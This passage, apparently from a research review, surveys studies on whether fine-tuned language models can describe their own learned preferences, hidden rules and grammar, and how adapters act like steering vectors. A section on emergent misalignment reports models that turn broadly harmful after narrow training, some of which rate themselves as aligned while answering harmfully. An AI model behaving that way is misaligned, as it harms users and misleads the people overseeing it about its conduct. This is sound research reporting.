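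A separate test in the paper, on the Qwen model, provides a rough substitute for the missing baseline. When the researchers added the internal change learned from risky choices and asked about code, between 18% and 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they added the change learned from insecure code and asked about risk, 10% or 11% did. Scores of 0.82 and 1.00 are far above these rates.

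Most of the questions about risk and code are forced-choice tests or ratings. The word game has the most open questions and the lowest scores, as the experiments on people would suggest. But it also involves a different model and a different kind of behavior to describe, so the wording of the questions may not be the reason for the low scores.

In all three tasks, the model had no examples in the prompt and no description to repeat, but during training it may have separately learned to choose gambles and to call itself a gambler. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility about Betley's results in *Self-Interpretability* and acknowledge that it also applies to their own.

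### One hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can describe something more detailed than a broad leaning. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking only has to choose correctly between two possibilities, so they trained models on preferences with five parts, each with its own direction and strength.

The researchers made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for the vacuums were suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration.

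For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character then chose whichever option *o* had the higher total:

score(*o*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*o*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*o*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*o*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*o*<sub>4</sub> + *w*<sub>5</sub>*o*<sub>5</sub>

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight on the first attribute and *o*<sub>1</sub> is the option's value on it, rescaled so that values in feet and decibels can be added. A negative weight means the character wants less of that attribute.

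In one pair of vacuums, option A has a hose 14 feet longer than option B's but 329 air watts less suction. Suppose Bourne gives hose reach a weight of +60, suction −30, and everything else zero. Suppose also that hose reach varies over 28 feet and suction over 658 air watts, so each difference is half the range. The longer hose puts A ahead by 60 × 0.5 = 30 points. The weaker suction adds another 15 because Bourne's weight on suction is negative, so he picks A.

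The researchers generated 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on them. The examples contained the options and the choices, but not the weights.

Fine-tuning does not always instill exactly what the examples contain, so the researchers next measured which weights the models were actually using. Each model made 50 new choices for each character, each in its own prompt. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these choices, which estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds of choosing an option. If *p* is the probability of choosing option *a* over option *b*, then

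log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>5</sub>*d*<sub>5</sub>

where each *d* is the difference between the two options on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range. The fitted values β<sub>1</sub> to β<sub>5</sub> are the learned weights. They correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

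The researchers then gave the model a character and a pair of options, and asked it to report how heavily it had weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to 100, without revealing its decision. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. The models made choices and reported weights in separate prompts, so they could not work out their weights by looking back at their choices.

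The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights the models used.

| What the model described | Training so far | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 characters' random preferences | None (the original model) | .10 | −.01 |
| The same | Examples of choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same | Examples of choices and of correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences of 100 new characters, with no training on their choices | Choices of the original characters | .46 | .40 |
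| The same | Choices and correct reports for the original characters | .71 | .70 |

The original models are a control for common sense. Most people like high ceilings, and if some of that preference survived the fine-tuning, it could have influenced both a model's choices and its reports, making them agree. In that case, the original models' answers should also have fitted the learned weights, because those models have the same common sense. Their answers hardly fitted, so the fine-tuned models' accuracy came from the examples.

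Reports can reach a correlation of .54 with little information about the strength of each preference, although Plunkett and colleagues describe them as quantitative. If a model always reported +100 or −100, depending on whether a character wants more or less of an attribute, and got every direction right, its reports would correlate at about .87 with weights drawn evenly from the whole range. With four directions in five right, the correlation would still be about .52. The results therefore show that the models can report the direction of most of the preferences, but not how well they can report the strengths. The reports may be more accurate than the correlation suggests, because 50 choices give only a noisy estimate of five weights, and that noise lowers the correlation.

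It is also debatable whether these tendencies belong to the model or to Macbeth. The prompt asks the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it could treat his taste in condos as a fact about him. But the model makes choices that fit that taste, and it can describe the taste without having read a description of it.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models further on correct answers to the reporting question for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. This training raised the correlations to .74 and .75. The models could not have memorized the answers, because the reporting examples included none of the tested characters' weights.

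The researchers used the original random weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights would have described the models' behavior more precisely. Where the two differed, the models had probably moved back toward common-sense preferences, which the researchers did not want to train them to report. Some of the improvement may still come from practice with the format. For instance, a model learns from the examples that negative weights are as common as positive ones, which it might not expect of someone buying a refrigerator.

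The third experiment used 100 new characters facing new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had seen no examples of these characters' choices, so they relied on the preferences they already attributed to the characters, which the researchers estimated from 100 choices per character. Training the models to report on the original characters improved their reports on the new ones, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The training therefore also helped the models report preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into them.

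This last result is harder to interpret, because the preferences are no longer random. A model presumably chooses Valjean's cereal by common sense, and anyone with common sense could guess its preferences. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior no better than their answers about AI agents in general. They also found that the rates at which models agree with things correlate strongly from one model to another, so a generic description will fit any particular model fairly well. Testing whether GPT-4o's reports match its own choices better than they match GPT-4o-mini's choices could settle the matter.

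### Models that became harmful

In the experiments so far, the training examples showed the tendency that the model later described, but some fine-tuning also has side effects that the examples don't show. In a second study in 2025, Betley and other colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their models learned to write insecure code and then also gave toxic answers to prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material, which suggests that the harm depends on what the examples imply about the code's writer.

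In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether misaligned models describe themselves as harmful. They used the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. Then they tried to reverse the effect by training the trivia models on the same questions with correct answers, and the code models on tasks with secure solutions. Including the three originals, they had 15 models to compare.

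To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as insults, prejudice and dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5. For each prompt, the researchers used only the score of the most harmful answer, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

For the self-ratings, they used six pairs of opposites, including harmless and harmful, good and evil, and honest and dishonest. The models rated themselves on each pair in four ways:

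- They chose between the two words.
- They placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They rated how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described them.
- They answered an unrelated question under a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French" and harmful ones in German, so that the choice of language gave the self-rating.

The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.04 for self-rated misalignment, averaged over the six pairs. These averages rose to 0.71 and 0.67 after training on wrong trivia answers, and to 0.39 and 0.38 after training on insecure code. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

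The individual models show where the agreement breaks down. The self-ratings below are for the pair harmless and harmful, with 1 the most harmful.

| Model | Harmfulness after harmful training | Harmfulness after correction | Self-rating after harmful training | Self-rating after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
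| Trivia, nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Code, full | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The full-size models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behavior. In the two smaller trivia models, the correction lowered the self-rating much more than it lowered the harmfulness of the behavior. The nano model still scored 0.60 for harmfulness but rated itself at 0.17. The mini model trained on code became less harmful, but its self-rating went up slightly.

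The correlation of 0.79 is partly due to the three original models, which are at or near the bottom on both measures. It is about 0.66 among the 12 fine-tuned models and about 0.4 among the six corrected ones, although six models are too few to establish much. The self-ratings are better at distinguishing a badly damaged model from an original one than at showing whether a correction has worked.

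The gap between harmfulness scores and self-ratings in the small corrected models may be less serious than it looks, because the harmfulness score reflects the worst of ten answers and the self-rating is an average. A model that gives nine harmless answers and one very harmful one gets a high harmfulness score but could still reasonably rate itself as mostly harmless.

A more basic problem with the trivia models is that they learned to give wrong answers. When asked whether it is helpful or unhelpful, such a model may say "unhelpful" simply because that is the wrong answer. If so, training it on correct answers would reverse its reply. Vaugrante and colleagues report that these models rated themselves most harshly when choosing between two words and least harshly when giving a number, which would make sense if they were picking the wrong word.

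The code models' self-ratings are also doubtful, although these models did not learn to give wrong answers to questions. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, the models often replied with random or irrelevant text, such as code. In two of the four formats, an answer that fitted neither option counted as 0.5, so enough such answers would raise a self-rating well above the original models' 0.04 even if the model never described itself.

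The comparisons rule out some explanations. The original models show that GPT-4.1 does not call itself harmful by default. The corrected models had more fine-tuning than the harmful ones but mostly rated themselves as less harmful, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the harmful models' high self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that harmful training may teach a model to describe itself as harmful, as another learned behavior, without the model examining itself.

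It is also unclear what corrective training changes in a model. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, made GPT-4.1 harmful by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, then tried four kinds of harmless training: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions, and distinguishing its own summaries from another model's. Each lowered the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Recovery evidently does not require a model to unlearn the particular examples that made it harmful.

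Tagade and colleagues also asked harmful models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave widely varying answers and often failed to name their real developer, but GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself normally. If harmful training had replaced the usual assistant with a single villainous character, the answers should have been more uniform.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

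Weckauff, who had worked on the GPT-4.1 study, then ran a similar one with Zhang and Andriushchenko, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then gave each resulting model descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system 96 to 100% of the time. Their self-descriptions were fair, since for 87 to 93% of the test questions, at least one in ten of their answers was harmful. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time, yet by the same measure they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

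The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

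The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Weckauff and colleagues also used the earlier study's self-ratings, which run from aligned to misaligned. The three models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before training. In the GPT-4.1 study, the insecure-code models averaged 0.40, and Vaugrante and colleagues took such a rise over the original model's score as evidence of self-awareness. But 0.40 is still on the aligned side of the midpoint, so a model with that score may well call itself aligned whenever it has to choose.

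Even the accurate self-descriptions don't show that a model has examined itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model trained on harmful advice takes on the character of a malicious assistant. When asked what it is like, it can answer in that character, just as it does when giving advice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires more than accuracy for introspection, adding that the description must depend on the state it describes.

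The insecure-code model's denials also contrast with the results of the narrower code task, in which a coding version of the same Qwen model gave self-aware answers 82% of the time when asked about its code. Weckauff's model had to say what kind of AI system it was, and got it wrong every time. A model may be able to describe what its training examples had in common but not the side effects of training on them. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same model both kinds of question.

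## Models asked to state a hidden rule or fact

Stating a hidden rule is harder than naming a tendency such as risk-taking, because there are many more possible wrong answers. It is also closer to what psychologists ask of people in the grammar and sequence tasks, where the experimenter hides a specific pattern in the examples and can check the answer against it.

### Five things hidden in the examples

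In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores show what models could do in 2024. The last column of the table is for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the model has to infer | What one training example contains | Training examples | Result when asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Which city a code number stands for | The distance or direction to a known city | 25,225 | Right city 56% of the time |
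| Coin | How often a coin lands heads | One flip | 6,000 | Above the baseline but low |
| Function | The arithmetic behind a made-up name | Usually one input and its output | 96,000 | Most simple functions right, harder ones not |
| Mixture | Two functions, neither of which has a name | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | 6,000 | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | The values of eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even | 32,000 | 80% probability on the right value |

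In the city task, five code numbers stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One training prompt was "The geodesic distance between Santiago and City 50337 in kilometers is", and the response was "11,800 kilometers". This puts the city on a large circle around Santiago. Distances to many other cities narrow it down to Paris, even though the researchers randomly shifted each distance by up to 200 kilometers. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer.

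The model then had to answer questions such as "What city encodes to City 50337?" with no distances in the prompt. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It also picked the right typical food from five options 57% of the time when the other four came from nearby countries. It had some help, because every prompt began with instructions explaining that a GPS company had given real cities code numbers.

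A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous, so the researchers shuffled the names and measured how often the fine-tuned model named each city regardless of which code number was in the question. They used this comparison because the original model usually refused to guess what an unknown code number meant. A model that knew the five cities but not which code belonged to which would average 20% at most. In the function task, which had 19 functions, the same kind of guessing would score about 5%.

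Each function had a name made of six random letters. In one training example, a short program applied the function "kwoats" to −75, and the response was −19. Only one of the 19 functions, dividing by 4 and rounding down, gives that result, but the model had no list of functions to choose from. The researchers tested the model by asking it to define a named function in one line of Python. They ran its answer on a range of inputs, so a correct definition counted however it was written.

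GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions. It could also work backward from an output to an input, which it had never practiced. In a second set of functions, it could define even unusual ones such as *x* + 883. Yet it had trouble with functions such as 3*x* + 2 and −5*x* + 3, although its training included extra exercises with both. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference and suspect that some of it is noise.

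In the coin task, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline at identifying which side a biased coin favored, but it could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 could do both. When the researchers asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips, every model preferred 80, including those trained on coins with a 70% bias. For those models, 70 matched the coins, but 80 was closer to their own behavior, because they had learned to predict the favored side about 82% of the time. When the researchers compared the models' free answers with the learned probabilities instead of the real ones, GPT-3.5's score fell and GPT-4's rose, so it remains unclear whether the models were reporting the real probabilities or the learned ones.

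The mixture task produced the result most like those from grammar experiments. For each training example, the researchers picked one of two functions at random and showed GPT-3.5 three inputs with their outputs. They never named the functions or mentioned that there were two. The model learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when it had to pick the two functions from a list of five.

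Fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. Given up to 200 training examples in its prompt and asked the same questions, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baselines on cities, coins and parity. On the two function tasks, it beat the baselines but did worse than the fine-tuned models. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing before it answered. Still, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. If GPT-3.5 could not find the answer with 200 examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have found it by recalling memorized examples when asked. It more likely worked out during training that City 50337 is Paris.

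On all four tasks that both models learned, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at answering questions about what it had learned. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so better training performance doesn't explain its advantage there.

### Ten simple rules about words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found that models almost always failed to state rules that are easy to put into words. They did most of the work by June 2023 and fine-tuned GPT-3, an even older model. Their rules sort strings of five words into true and false, for example by whether a string starts with the word "lizard" or contains a digit. The researchers themselves needed 16 labeled strings to work out all the rules.

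Each prompt contained 32 labeled strings and a new one to label. GPT-3 was unreliable at this, so the researchers fine-tuned it and kept ten rules on which it then made no mistakes. They trained it further on tricky strings, such as one containing "parisian" when the rule required "paris". It then labeled more than 90% of both ordinary and tricky strings correctly for all ten rules.

Then they asked it to state the rules, and none of its 200 answers was correct. They fine-tuned it again on 500 correct explanations, always leaving out the rule they were about to test. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

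After this last round of training, the model often identified the right word but not the right condition. For strings that end with "sharp", it wrote that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun. That answer would help someone sort the strings, much like the fragments that students pick up from a grammar, but it scored zero. Honovich and colleagues used a more lenient test in 2023. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), they had models write instructions for the task behind a set of examples, then tested the instructions by carrying them out on new inputs. Mathews and colleagues tested people's instructions in much the same way in 1989.

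Choosing between two rules was only slightly easier for GPT-3. Before it was trained on explanations, it averaged 54% across the ten rules, where guessing would give 50%. It chose correctly 84% of the time when the rule was that a string contains two given words, but only 8% of the time when the rule was that a string does not start with a given word. A score of 8% is too low to come from guessing, so the model must have systematically chosen the wrong description. Training it to choose between descriptions of other rules raised the average to 79%.

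These failures are weak evidence about whether a model can report what training has taught it, because the labeled strings were still in the prompt when Sherburn and colleagues asked for the rule. GPT-3 was also a base model, trained to continue text but not to answer questions. GPT-4, which had been trained to answer questions, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time with 64 labeled strings in the prompt and no further fine-tuning, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on the same test. Each score covers only the three rules that model applied best, so GPT-4 might have done worse on all 29.

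### People and newer models on the same puzzles

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that gives people and models the same puzzles and scores acting on a rule separately from stating it. The puzzles are set in a text adventure in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon. Under one rule, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its color. A ranger needs a colossal weapon and a berserker a grey one, so a guardian who is both needs a colossal grey weapon.

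The player reads accounts of earlier quests, mixed with irrelevant ones, and then faces a combination that did not appear in any of them. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule. The score for acting rewards players who succeed without trying every option, and the other measures whether they can state the rule.

Seven people beat the best of six models by 13% on acting and by a wider margin, 30%, on stating the rule. But the human sample was tiny, and two of the seven were linguists. The models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the cheaper versions in their families, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models often produce correct outputs without having worked out the rule behind them.

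### Invented languages and strings of letters

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) repeated three human experiments on artificial languages, using OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini in place of people. Of the two, o3-mini is trained to reason before answering. All the material was in the prompt, so no training took place, and the models could still see the examples when answering questions about them.

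In the first experiment, the models read short stories containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns formed their plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns. Ma and Xu asked the models how they had decided and what patterns they had observed. They ran the experiment 15 times for each version of the language.

| Model | Nouns with "-ka" | New plurals given "-ka" | Runs that noticed a regular ending | Runs that named "-ka" |
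|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 5 of 9 | 41.7% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| gpt-4o | 3 of 9 | 5.0% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 5 of 9 | 75.6% | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 3 of 9 | 56.7% | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Adults in the original study used "-ka" 65% and 52% of the time, so o3-mini behaved much like them. In the first version of the language, gpt-4o used "-ka" fairly often but never identified it as the regular ending, which looks like implicit learning. However, gpt-4o used "-ka" more in runs where it identified some regular pattern (a correlation of 0.53), so its ability to use the ending was connected to its ability to report it.

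The second language had two kinds of short marker words, and each kind could come only before its own set of longer words. The models saw 24 correct sentences and judged whether 96 others were correct. In every run, gpt-4o could explain the difference between markers and longer words, but it could never say which markers went with which words. Yet it accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, half of which broke only this pairing rule.

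A model that had learned the pairings implicitly would produce this pattern, but so would a cautious model that accepted only sentences close to the examples. The second explanation fits o3-mini, which rejected nearly everything. In many runs, it reported fairly accurately that it had found no general rule and had compared each sentence with the examples, which was a poor strategy.

The third experiment used grammars of the kind Reber introduced. The models judged 120 strings of letters, such as XXVJ, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars, as people had. Ma and Xu then asked seven questions about details, such as which letters tend to come first and which tend to follow XT. The models answered more of these correctly for the simpler grammar. The questions resemble the letter-by-letter test that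 Dienes and colleagues gave people. Ma and Xu did not ask the models to state the rules in their own words.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on strings from such a grammar and then asked it for the rules. A simulation in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is a partial precedent. It trained neural networks on the strings from an experiment in which people judged strings and bet on their judgments. The networks made 3 passes through the material to represent implicit learning and 12 to represent explicit learning, so the two conditions differ in the amount of training, not in whether the network can report anything. The missing experiment would need a new grammar, because current models have probably been trained on descriptions of Reber's.

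The closest substitute is an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to favor words that begin with vowels. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first trained the model on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, uses such words. They then fine-tuned it over seven rounds on responses in which the share of these words rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The responses did not mention Axolotl or the vowel rule.

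After each round, the researchers asked the model 100 times for its name and how it behaved. It mentioned the vowel rule most often after the second round. It then mentioned the rule less often, apart from another peak after the fifth round, even though it followed the rule much more from the fourth round onward.

Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have made the model forget the earlier descriptions. The habit may also have interfered with the reports, since a model that avoids words beginning with consonants will have trouble producing "words", "begin" or "vowels". Because the model's training included descriptions of the rule, the experiment does not show whether the model could have inferred the rule from examples alone.

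### Whether models can report their knowledge of English

Language models that write English have learned a far larger grammar than any of these. As with native speakers, their answers to questions about the language can be inconsistent with how they use it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two in 21 models with publicly available weights.

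They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could measure its preference without asking:

preference = log *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>)

where *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) is the probability of the first sentence and *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>) that of the second. A positive number means that the model is more likely to produce the first. The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other.

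The models usually preferred the grammatical sentence by both measures. But on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the strength of a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25.

A model's answers could match its own probabilities because all good models prefer similar sentences. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether model A's answers predicted A's probabilities better than a very similar model B's. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers that started their training. If A had privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better than B's, even after allowing for how similar the two models were. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either in this test or in a simpler experiment where models chose which of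 two words better continued a text.

This null result does not rule out a small effect. The most similar models have nearly the same probabilities, so even a model with some access to its own probabilities would have little advantage over a very similar one. The experiment also tested an unusually fine-grained kind of report. A native speaker can tell that "the cats sleeps" is wrong but probably could not report how much less likely she is to say it. The experiment is good evidence that models do not answer questions about grammar by reading their own probabilities, but weaker evidence that they cannot report any of what they know.

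More recent models are better at answering questions about grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) defines an "inarticulate gap", the accuracy of a model's probabilities minus the accuracy of its answers. In the languages with the most training text, the gap shrinks from 0.228 in small models to 0.038 in large ones. The gap averages 0.219 for the Llama 3 models but −0.062 for Gemma 4, whose answers are more accurate than its probabilities. Such a model can put its knowledge of grammar into words, but its answers may come from what it has read about grammar, which would not help it report a rule that nobody has written about.

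### What makes a rule easy to state

Models are best at stating a hidden rule or fact when the answer is short and uses familiar terms. For example, "Paris" is a single word, and *x* + 883 is a familiar kind of expression with an unfamiliar number in it. This pattern is compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation that such results come from the effect of a steering vector that pushes the model toward one concept.

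A model can also mistake a city for a more familiar one. When Treutlein and colleagues tried Ankara as the unknown city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They chose five famous cities for this reason, so GPT-3.5 would probably have identified an ordinary town much less than 56% of the time.

Models do worse when an answer has several parts or requires an exact amount. GPT-3.5 could state functions that add or multiply, but struggled with those that do both. It could identify that *x* + 5 adds something small, and which side a coin favored, but couldn't give the number in either case. Plunkett and colleagues' models likewise reported the direction of most of their preferences, but it is unclear how well they could report the strengths.

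A label probably also helps, because a model may attach what it learns to a name like "City 50337", which appears in all the examples about Paris. The two functions in the mixture task had no names, and GPT-3.5 could rarely identify them. But it also had to find two functions instead of one, so the experiment does not show which difficulty mattered more.

None of this explains why GPT-3 could not state the short, familiar and simple rule that a string ends with "sharp". GPT-4 scored much higher, which suggests that GPT-3's own limitations caused the failure, and that stronger models can state rules that weaker models follow but cannot state.

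The grammar that Dienes, Perruchet and their colleagues used has 13 permitted steps and no short name. A model fine-tuned on its strings would probably describe it badly, though it might report fragments, as students do.

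## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Models are best at describing a learned behavior when it has a short, familiar name. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on such a behavior strengthens one concept the model already had, which then affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations depend on the text. After the final layer, the model uses the latest token's activations to compute how likely each possible next token is.

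A list of numbers can also represent an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the output toward a concept. The operation, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) set out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, is

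*h*′ = *h* + *sv*

where *h* is the activations at one layer, *v* is the steering vector and *s* is its strength. Researchers usually find *v* by giving the model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as formal and informal ones, and averaging the differences in its activations. They can also train *v* directly, by freezing every weight and adjusting only the numbers in *v* until the model gives the desired answers.

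Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0.

### Why an adapter can act like a steering vector

Most of the experiments on self-description fine-tune models with low-rank adapters, the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Although this changes the model's weights, it resembles steering because the adapter adds a term to the original output of one step of the model. For an input *x*, that term is (α/*r*)*BAx*, and training sets only the small matrices *A* and *B*.

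When the rank *r* is 1, *B* is a single column of numbers and *A* is a single row. Multiplying *A* by the input *x* gives one number, which multiplies *B*. Suppose *B* is (2, −1, 3), *A* is (1, 0, 2) and α/*r* is 1.

| Input *x* | *Ax* | What the adapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 1) | 5 | (10, −5, 15) |
| (2, −4, 0) | 2 | (4, −2, 6) |
| (2, 3, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 7, −1) | −1 | (−2, 1, −3) |

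A rank-1 adapter always adds a multiple of *B*, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. The adapter can therefore still treat texts differently, for instance by adding nothing to most of them. It acts like a steering vector only if *Ax* is roughly the same for every text. An adapter of higher rank *r* can add any combination of up to *r* independent vectors.

### A model trained to be cautious

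Wang and colleagues examined adapters in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights that anyone can download. Their adapters had rank 64, so they were not mathematically limited to one direction. On the choices between gambles and safe bets, an adapter in one layer worked as well as adapters in every layer if that layer was roughly between the 20th and the 30th. Layer 22 worked best.

*Interim Research Report*, an earlier account of the risk experiments on this model, describes the training data as 288 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. In one, the model picks a meme to post. Meme A will definitely get 100 likes, while meme B will get either 1,000 or none. The safe answer was sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model could not succeed by always choosing the same letter.

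Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of 20 tokens in a training question and 20 tokens in a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They compared the 40 vectors in pairs, and almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1, ignoring the sign. The adapter was adding vectors along essentially one direction, even in text unrelated to the training question. The city and function tasks gave the same result.

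Ignoring the sign leaves open whether the adapter sometimes pushed the opposite way. The *Interim Research Report* compared what a smaller adapter added across about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry. The similarities were close to 1 for every token except the first, which suggests that this adapter pushed in nearly the same direction on the rest.

To find out what the direction meant, Wang and colleagues compared it with the directions the model uses to produce each token. For the model trained to be cautious, the ten tokens with the closest directions included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, as well as "clarinet". The *Interim Research Report* lists "thrilling" and "exhilarating" among the tokens furthest from a similar vector.

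None of these matches is close. The best scored 0.08, compared with 0.07 for the Tokyo vector from the city task, whose nearest tokens were gibberish. The evidence for interpreting the vectors is instead that so many of the nearest words share a meaning. Only the vectors from the risk task could be interpreted this way.

The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they trained on the same questions and added only at the last token before the model's answer. The model with this vector described its attitude to risk at least as well as the model with the adapter, although none of the training questions had asked about that attitude.

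Wang and colleagues explain these results with what they call a fuzzy hypothesis. The original model already represents the concept of caution, and many parts of the model use that representation for different purposes. Training finds a vector that activates it. This makes the model more likely to choose the 100 certain likes in the meme question, and more likely to use words such as "cautious" when someone asks about its attitude to risk.

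On this account, the model's cautious choices and its description of itself as cautious have a common cause, and the model does not work out that it is cautious by observing its choices. This would be a form of causal bypassing, in which training produces a behavior and a correct description of it without the description depending on the behavior.

### Whether self-description has its own mechanism

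The *Interim Research Report* tested whether choosing and self-describing involve different parts of the model. It used four sets of ten questions: questions about the model itself, much the same questions without the word "you", questions that called for choices in an unfamiliar format, and some of the original multiple-choice questions. The researchers added the caution vector at each of the model's 48 layers, one layer at a time, and measured how far it moved the answers toward safety or risk.

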